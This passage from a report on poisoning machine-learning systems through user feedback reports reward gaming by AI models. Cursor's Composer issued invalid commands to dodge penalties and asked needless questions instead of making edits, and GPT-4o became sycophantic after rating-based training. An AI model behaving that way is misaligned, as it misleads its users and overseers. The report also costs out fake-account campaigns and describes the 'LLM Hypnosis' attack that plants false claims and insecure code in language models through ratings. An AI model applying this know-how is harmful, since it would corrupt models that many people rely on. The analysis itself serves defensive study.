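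Poisoning ranked first, with a score of 7.0, for a system that directs traffic in a mobile network. The attacker controls infected phones whose traffic can become training data, and he might use it to plant a backdoor that gives his own devices priority.

The system owners generally agreed with the rankings, and three experts gave the rankings an average accuracy score of 9 out of 10. This support is limited because the owners saw FRAME's list before judging it and nobody attacked the systems. The success rates also come from academic papers, so they depend on the generous assumptions that Grosse and colleagues criticise.

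For a private stream, the questionnaire's biggest gap is that it doesn't cover the size of the training set, the memory window or any contribution cap. A filter trained on 100,000 examples and one trained on 300 million could get the same score, even if poisoning the first took 1,010 malicious examples and poisoning the second took three million. Retraining frequency also gets a single score, although frequent retraining can help an attacker learn from his mistakes but also remove his poison sooner if the memory window is short.

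### The price of 303,000 accounts

In the opening example, an attacker needed 303,000 accounts to supply 1% of a large service's training data. Most online platforms ask a new user to enter a code sent by text message, and vendors sell those codes. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced an index of the codes' daily prices across 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

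The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. Verifying a fake account cost $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers need photo ID. Prices also varied by platform, from $0.08 for Meta to $1.02 for WhatsApp.

The table applies three of the national averages to attacks of different sizes, with a cap of ten examples per account over the period in memory.

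| Attack | Accounts | At $0.10 | At $0.26 | At $4.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% share, 300 million benign examples | 303,000 | $30,300 | $78,780 | $1.49 million |
| 250 examples, with 1 submission in 100 sampled | 2,500 | $250 | $650 | $12,325 |
| 1% share, 300,000 honest labels | 303 | $30 | $79 | $1,494 |
| 1% share, 100,000 benign examples | 101 | $10 | $26 | $498 |

At US prices, a serious criminal group could afford even the largest attack, and the small ones cost less than a night in a hotel. At $0.26 each, 100,000 verifications cost $26,000, about a hundredth of what Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate it would cost to buy 100,000 phones. An attacker who emulated the phones instead would still have to get them past an app's device checks.

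These figures are closer to a minimum than to a full budget, because a verification is only a text message with a code. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large seller and over 90% with another. Much of the difference came from virtual phone numbers, which are cheap but which many platforms can now recognise. Numbers from physical SIM cards are harder to tell from a normal customer's. If a seller charged for failed attempts, a 21% success rate would raise the bill for 303,000 accounts from $78,780 to about $375,000.

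New accounts may also be of little use. If an operator ignored feedback from accounts less than three months old, the attacker would have to maintain hundreds of thousands of them for that long, with enough ordinary activity to look real. If the operator deleted half the accounts every month, replacing them would cost about $39,000 a month at the US price. But accounts that survive can contribute again in the next window, and the attacker can use them for spam or sell them afterwards, which spreads the cost.

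Supply is a smaller obstacle. Sellers keep millions of verifications in stock for the US and the UK, although only some would work for any one service. Websites also sell ready-made accounts, and the security company DomainTools reports in *SecuritySnack* (2026) that these sites have kept expanding since December 2024. It blames weak fraud prevention at the major email providers in particular.

Hijacked accounts avoid much of the trouble with new ones because they already have a history, and their owners' normal use helps to hide the false reports. The 1.1 million suspicious accounts that Ramachandran and colleagues identified suggest that spammers learned this long ago. The Cambridge index doesn't include prices for hijacked accounts.

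An insider may not need any accounts. A contribution cap on users doesn't restrict the people who label the data, so a dishonest labeller who handles a few hundred items a day could supply 250 poisoned examples in a day or two. His price would depend on his grievances and his fear of being caught, and the employees in the 2022 survey apparently did it without being paid.

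## How new ways of collecting data and updating models change the barriers

The number of accounts an attacker has to buy depends on how much honest data the operator gathers before each update, and some companies have cut the time between updates from days to hours. The best-documented example is Cursor, a code editor that trains its AI models on its users' reactions. These models generate code, while spam filters and malware detectors are classifiers, but accepting a suggestion is still a feedback signal, like clicking "not spam", and anyone with an account can send it.

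Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reported in 2025 that the model handled over 400 million requests a day. Cursor trained it with reinforcement learning, a method that makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a high reward. In a simplified version of Cursor's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

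0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore pushes the model to show only those suggestions that users accept more than a quarter of the time.

An attacker could accept bad suggestions on purpose so that the model shows them more often. Suppose honest users accept a certain suggestion 20% of the time, and a fraction f of all reactions to it come from an attacker who always accepts. The acceptance rate in the data is then 0.2(1 − f) + f, which reaches 25% when f is 6.25%. If honest users react to that suggestion 1,000 times per update cycle, the attacker needs 67 false acceptances. If honest users accepted it only 5% of the time, the attacker would need 267 to reach the same 25%.

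These numbers depend on how often the suggestion comes up, and hardly at all on Tab's total traffic. They are calculated as if the model learned everything it could from the data, and with a simpler reward than the one Cursor really uses. The attacker can't write the suggestion himself, because he can only reward something the model has already produced. But he chooses the code in his own editor, which influences what the model suggests.

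### What a shorter cycle changes

In 2025, Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and collect the data for the next one. It updates so often because this kind of training needs reactions to the current model, and each update makes earlier reactions out of date. The memory window is about one cycle long, although each version starts from the previous version's weights.

If requests arrive evenly through the day, a 1% poison share takes the following numbers.

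| Period | Honest requests | Malicious requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| One cycle of 1.5 hours | 25 million | 253,000 |
| One cycle of 2 hours | 33.3 million | 337,000 |
| 30 days | 12 billion | 121 million |

The true numbers are lower, because many requests don't lead to a suggestion and so produce no acceptance or rejection. If one request in ten led to a suggestion, supplying 1% of a cycle would take about 25,000 to 34,000 false reactions. An attacker could reduce this number further by choosing the quietest hours of the week.

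When a model is updated in short cycles, an attacker can supply a larger share of the data for one update by sending malicious requests within a single cycle. A million malicious requests would make up 0.008% of the data if spread over a month, but 2.9% of a cycle's data if sent within one two-hour cycle.

Shortening the update cycle also weakens contribution caps that are set per cycle. With a cap of ten requests per account per cycle, the attacker would need 33,700 accounts to supply 337,000 requests in one cycle. But with a two-hour cycle, he could reuse the same accounts every two hours, and each could contribute 3,600 requests in a month. An operator who shortens the cycle should therefore set the cap per day or per month.

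However, one burst may achieve little. Suppose, for illustration, that each update moves the model a tenth of the way towards the behaviour that the latest data rewards. An attacker with a 1% share of one cycle's data moves it a thousandth of the way to his target. When he stops, each cycle of honest data removes a tenth of the remaining effect, so about half is gone after seven cycles. That takes 14 hours with two-hour cycles and seven months with monthly ones. To move the model a twentieth of the way in one update, he would have to supply half the data, or about 33 million requests.

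A burst is therefore most useful to an attacker who needs the effect for only a few hours, or whose target is so rare that they can supply most of the data about it. In the second case the effect may also last, as a backdoor with a rare trigger can.

### Five hours to collect, train and test

Composer, another of Cursor's models, carries out programming tasks by editing files and running commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor releases a new checkpoint, or saved version of the model, as often as every five hours. In that time Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights and tests the result. It releases the checkpoint only if the tests show no significant decline.

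The volume of data makes poisoning harder. According to Jackson and colleagues, the rewards are so noisy that training needs large batches to make any progress, and an attacker needs more malicious examples to make up the same share of a larger batch. But averaging over a large batch removes only random noise, so malicious examples that consistently push the model in one direction still affect it.

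Testing every checkpoint should stop an attack that makes Composer generally worse, but it is less likely to stop a narrow one, for the same reasons that a golden set misses one small company's mail. The improvements that Cursor reported were small, with users keeping 2.28% more of the model's edits and sending 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. An attack that affected one request in 100,000 would not noticeably change averages like these.

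Frequent releases also make strict tests harder to sustain because they produce more false alarms. An operator that releases a checkpoint every five hours releases 144 in 30 days. A test that wrongly rejects 1% of good checkpoints would then raise one or two false alarms a month, compared with one about every eight years if releases were monthly. Engineers who keep investigating false alarms will be tempted to loosen the test. Slow attacks would also finish sooner, since a gradual shift spread over ten releases would take about two days instead of ten months.

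An attacker also learns faster, because with a five-hour cycle he could try several variations in a day. But the operator can also release a corrected model within hours of finding a problem.

Composer has already learned from faulty feedback without any attacker. Cursor originally discarded examples containing invalid commands, so the model learned to avoid a bad reward by issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed the second problem by monitoring how often the model edited code, and changed the reward.

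Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with when the rewards come from real users, who are trying to get work done and won't tolerate a model that only looks good on a test. The argument is persuasive for honest users, but it fails for users who set out to reward bad behaviour, and the post doesn't discuss them.

Cursor is also exploring two changes that would affect an attacker. As Composer takes on longer tasks, users will give feedback less often, though each piece will be more informative. With fewer honest reactions to dilute it, a false one would have more influence. Cursor also wants to adapt the model to particular organisations, which would shrink the pool of training data much further. If an organisation made 40,000 requests a day, or one in 10,000 of Tab's total, supplying 1% of its data would take about 400 requests a day. An outsider would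 struggle to add data to such a pool, but an employee would already be contributing to it.

These descriptions may be out of date, because SpaceX may have changed how the models learn since acquiring Cursor. Cursor (2026) announced the acquisition on 14 August, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that the editor became Grok Build in early December.

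### Conversations as training data

Chatbot companies disclose less about their update cycles but more about whose data they use. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, as of August 2026 the company may train on ChatGPT conversations and on tasks in Codex, its coding assistant, unless the user opts out. If a user who has opted out rates an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on that entire conversation. By default, it doesn't train on data from business customers or from developers who use its API.

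Anthropic lets consumer users choose whether it may train on their chats and coding sessions. It introduced this choice in 2025 (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*) and still offered it in July 2026 (*Updates to our Privacy Policy*). Like OpenAI, it treats commercial customers separately.

Under both sets of terms, outsiders with consumer accounts can submit material that may end up in training. They have less control than the attackers in most experiments on language models, who write whole training documents, because in a chat the model writes the replies. A conversation also has to get through whatever selection the company applies, and neither company says what fraction of conversations it uses or how much weight it gives to ratings.

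Opting out protects a user's privacy but can make the model easier to poison. Attackers don't opt out, so each honest user who does leaves less benign data to dilute the poison. In the example of a service with 300 million benign items in memory, if opt-outs removed half of them, an attacker would need 1.52 million malicious items for a 1% share instead of 3.03 million. Excluding business data has a similar effect, and it removes data from many of the people who use these models most carefully.

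How long a company keeps data affects how long poison lasts. Anthropic keeps the chats of users who allow training for five years, compared with 30 days for those who don't, and it also keeps feedback such as a thumbs-up for five years. Five years is an upper limit on how far back its training data could reach, since the company may not train on data that old. If it does, a malicious chat from January 2026 could still influence a model trained in late 2030. Keeping old records also lets an operator trace an attack back to its start and remove the malicious examples, which it can't do once the records are deleted.

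Anthropic also uses this data to improve its systems for detecting harmful content, whose task is much closer to a spam filter's. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang et al., 2026) found that a small number of malicious submissions can poison a safety classifier if its operator retrains it on synthetic examples generated from user submissions.

### When honest ratings changed ChatGPT

An accident in April 2025 showed that users' ratings can change a large commercial model's behaviour for everyone. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version became sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

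OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the shift worse. In a shorter account published a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

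Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model generally looked good, and the small group of users who compared it with the old version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model based on the automated tests and the user comparison.

The user comparison was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped cause it. Poisoned test data hid Kaspersky's attack on its own filter in much the same way. An operator who trains on ratings needs at least one test that doesn't depend on them.

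OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and by Sunday knew that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In those roughly four days, a company working at Composer's fastest pace would release about 19 checkpoints, all built on the faulty one. It would have to identify the first bad checkpoint and discard it along with everything after it.

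The incident is good evidence that the effects of user ratings can get past a serious set of release tests. It doesn't show how many false ratings an attacker would need, because the ratings came from ordinary users and were only one of several causes. A public outcry also made the change hard to miss, and a model that had started to recommend one insecure piece of code would have attracted much less attention. OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so an attacker would also have had to wait months to learn that an attempt had failed.

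### Planting a false claim with ratings

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) tested whether someone could do this deliberately. The attacker has an ordinary account, so he can write prompts and rate the answers, but he can't edit the answers or access the training data. He words his prompts so that the model sometimes gives a false answer, then gives that answer a thumbs-up. The operator later trains the model on his ratings and everyone else's.

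The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters. A public collection of ratings stood in for honest users' feedback. The attacker tried to make the model assert that an invented animal exists, repeat false financial news, or write code that skips a security check. In most tests, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were malicious.

The team first tested how much this kind of training could change a model in principle by giving the attacker privileged access to insert their own question-and-answer pairs directly. The model then chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice trials and gave it in 93% of open-ended answers. These figures are an upper bound, and ordinary users got weaker and much less consistent results.

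| What an ordinary user tried to plant | Type of test | Malicious examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | Multiple choice | 200 in 2,000 | 5% | 51% |
| Invented animal, with the test question in the prompt | Multiple choice | 200 in 2,000 | 5% | 65% |
| False financial news | Multiple choice | 200 in 2,000 | 34% | 81% |
| False financial news | Multiple choice | 100 with 10,000 clean | 34% | 73% |
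| Insecure code | Multiple choice | 200 in 2,000 | Not given | 53% |
| Insecure code | Open-ended | 200 in 2,000 | Not given | 60% |

The multiple-choice questions had only two options, so a model that picked at random would choose the false one half the time. The rise from 5% to 51% is large, but the model went from nearly always rejecting the invented animal to choosing it about as often as it would by guessing, so it had not reliably learned the false claim.

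The attack mostly failed on open-ended questions, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. With training sets of up to 5,000 examples, up to 40% of them malicious, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. In a preliminary run with 5,000 malicious examples in a set of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was the exception, probably because the model could already write it and the ratings only had to make it do so more often.

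The training method mattered too. Most of the experiments used KTO, which learns from separate good and bad ratings. With DPO, which learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, the false claim appeared in only 11% of multiple-choice trials and 5% of open-ended answers. These figures suggest that an operator could make the attack much weaker by using DPO instead of KTO, although Hillel and colleagues describe the two methods' results as comparable.

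A general release test would probably have missed all of this. After the attack with the invented animal, the model's score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning stayed around 60%, close to its earlier 63.2%.

### Whether an attacker could reach these shares

An attacker could not realistically supply 10% of the messages sent to a large chatbot. Consumers sent ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and the service had close to a billion weekly users by July 2026, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026). At the 2025 volume, an attacker would have to send about 290 million messages a day to account for 10% of the total.

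But the attack works through ratings, and people rate few answers. OpenAI doesn't publish the rate. If users rated one message in 1,000, the service would collect 2.6 million honest ratings a day, or 78 million in 30 days. The table shows what an attacker would need if each account were limited to ten ratings over that period, at $0.26 per account verification in the US.

| Share of ratings | False ratings | Accounts | Verification cost |
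|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.67 million | 867,000 | $225,000 |
| 1% | 788,000 | 78,800 | $20,500 |
| 0.1% | 78,100 | 7,810 | $2,030 |

The lowest share of malicious examples that Hillel and colleagues describe in detail is just under 1%, from the test with 100 malicious examples and 10,000 clean ones. A well-funded group could perhaps reach that share, but it would have to keep nearly 80,000 accounts looking genuine.

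The attack would be far easier if its success depended only on the number of poisoned examples, as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors. Hillel and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their own results, and suggest that clean ratings hardly weaken the attack because those ratings are unrelated to the false claim. If 100 examples were enough at any scale, the attacker would need ten accounts under the same cap, or one account with no cap.

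That would be a bold extrapolation, because their largest clean set had 10,000 examples and the imaginary service has 78 million ratings, 7,800 times as many. Among that many conversations, some honest ones would probably be about the same subject and contradict the false claim. An operator may also train on only a sample. If it drew 10,100 ratings at random from the month's total, the attacker would need to have supplied about 1% of all ratings, again roughly 788,000, for 100 of the sampled ratings to be malicious.

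The attacker must also elicit the false answers, but this is a smaller barrier. The team's prompts got the attacker's answer from GPT-5, a much stronger model, in 43% of attempts. At that rate, the attacker would need about 465 attempts to collect 200 false answers to reward. The team didn't train GPT-5 on the ratings, so this shows only that a stronger model can produce the answers.

The experiment also left out most of the defenses a company could use. A script assembled the malicious examples, many of them nearly identical, and no filter checked for repeated conversations or suspicious accounts. The team trained each model in a single run, without later rounds of honest feedback, so the results don't show how long a planted claim would last in a model that keeps updating. Commercial chatbots may also have safeguards that outsiders can't test.

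A smaller service is a more plausible target. A company that fine-tunes its own assistant on 2,000 customer ratings has as much data as the main experiments, and an attacker could supply a tenth of it with 20 accounts that each submit ten ratings. The attack would still work best for a behaviour that the model already shows occasionally, such as writing insecure code.

### The effect of each change

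The table compares each practice with a service that retrains at longer intervals on a large, mixed pool of data.

| Practice | Volume needed | Access | Knowledge | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updating every few hours | Much lower for a share of one cycle; about the same for a share of a month | Caps set per cycle let each account contribute more | Attacker sees results within hours | Common behaviours recover quickly; rare ones may not |
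| Training on acceptances and ratings | Lower, because only honest reactions dilute false ones | Open to any account holder, who can reward only what the model produces | Attacker has to guess which actions count and how much | Lasts until honest reactions contradict it |
| Training on chats unless users opt out | Lower as more honest users opt out | Open to consumer accounts; most business data excluded | Selection rules are secret | Depends on how long the operator reuses old chats |
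| Keeping chats for up to five years | Higher if old honest data stays in training | Attacker can start years in advance | Little change | Poison can return in later training, but the operator can trace and delete it |
| Adapting a model to one organisation | Much lower | Hard for outsiders, easy for employees | Employees can see how the model behaves | Longer if few colleagues correct it |
| Retraining on synthetic expansions of submissions | Fewer submissions | Open to anyone whose submissions the operator selects | Depends on how much the operator reveals | Depends on how long the operator keeps the synthetic data |
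| Using large batches | Higher for a given share | Little change | Batch size is usually secret | Little change |
| Testing every version before release | Little change | Little change | Attacker has to guess what the tests cover | Stops broad damage before release; narrow changes can pass |
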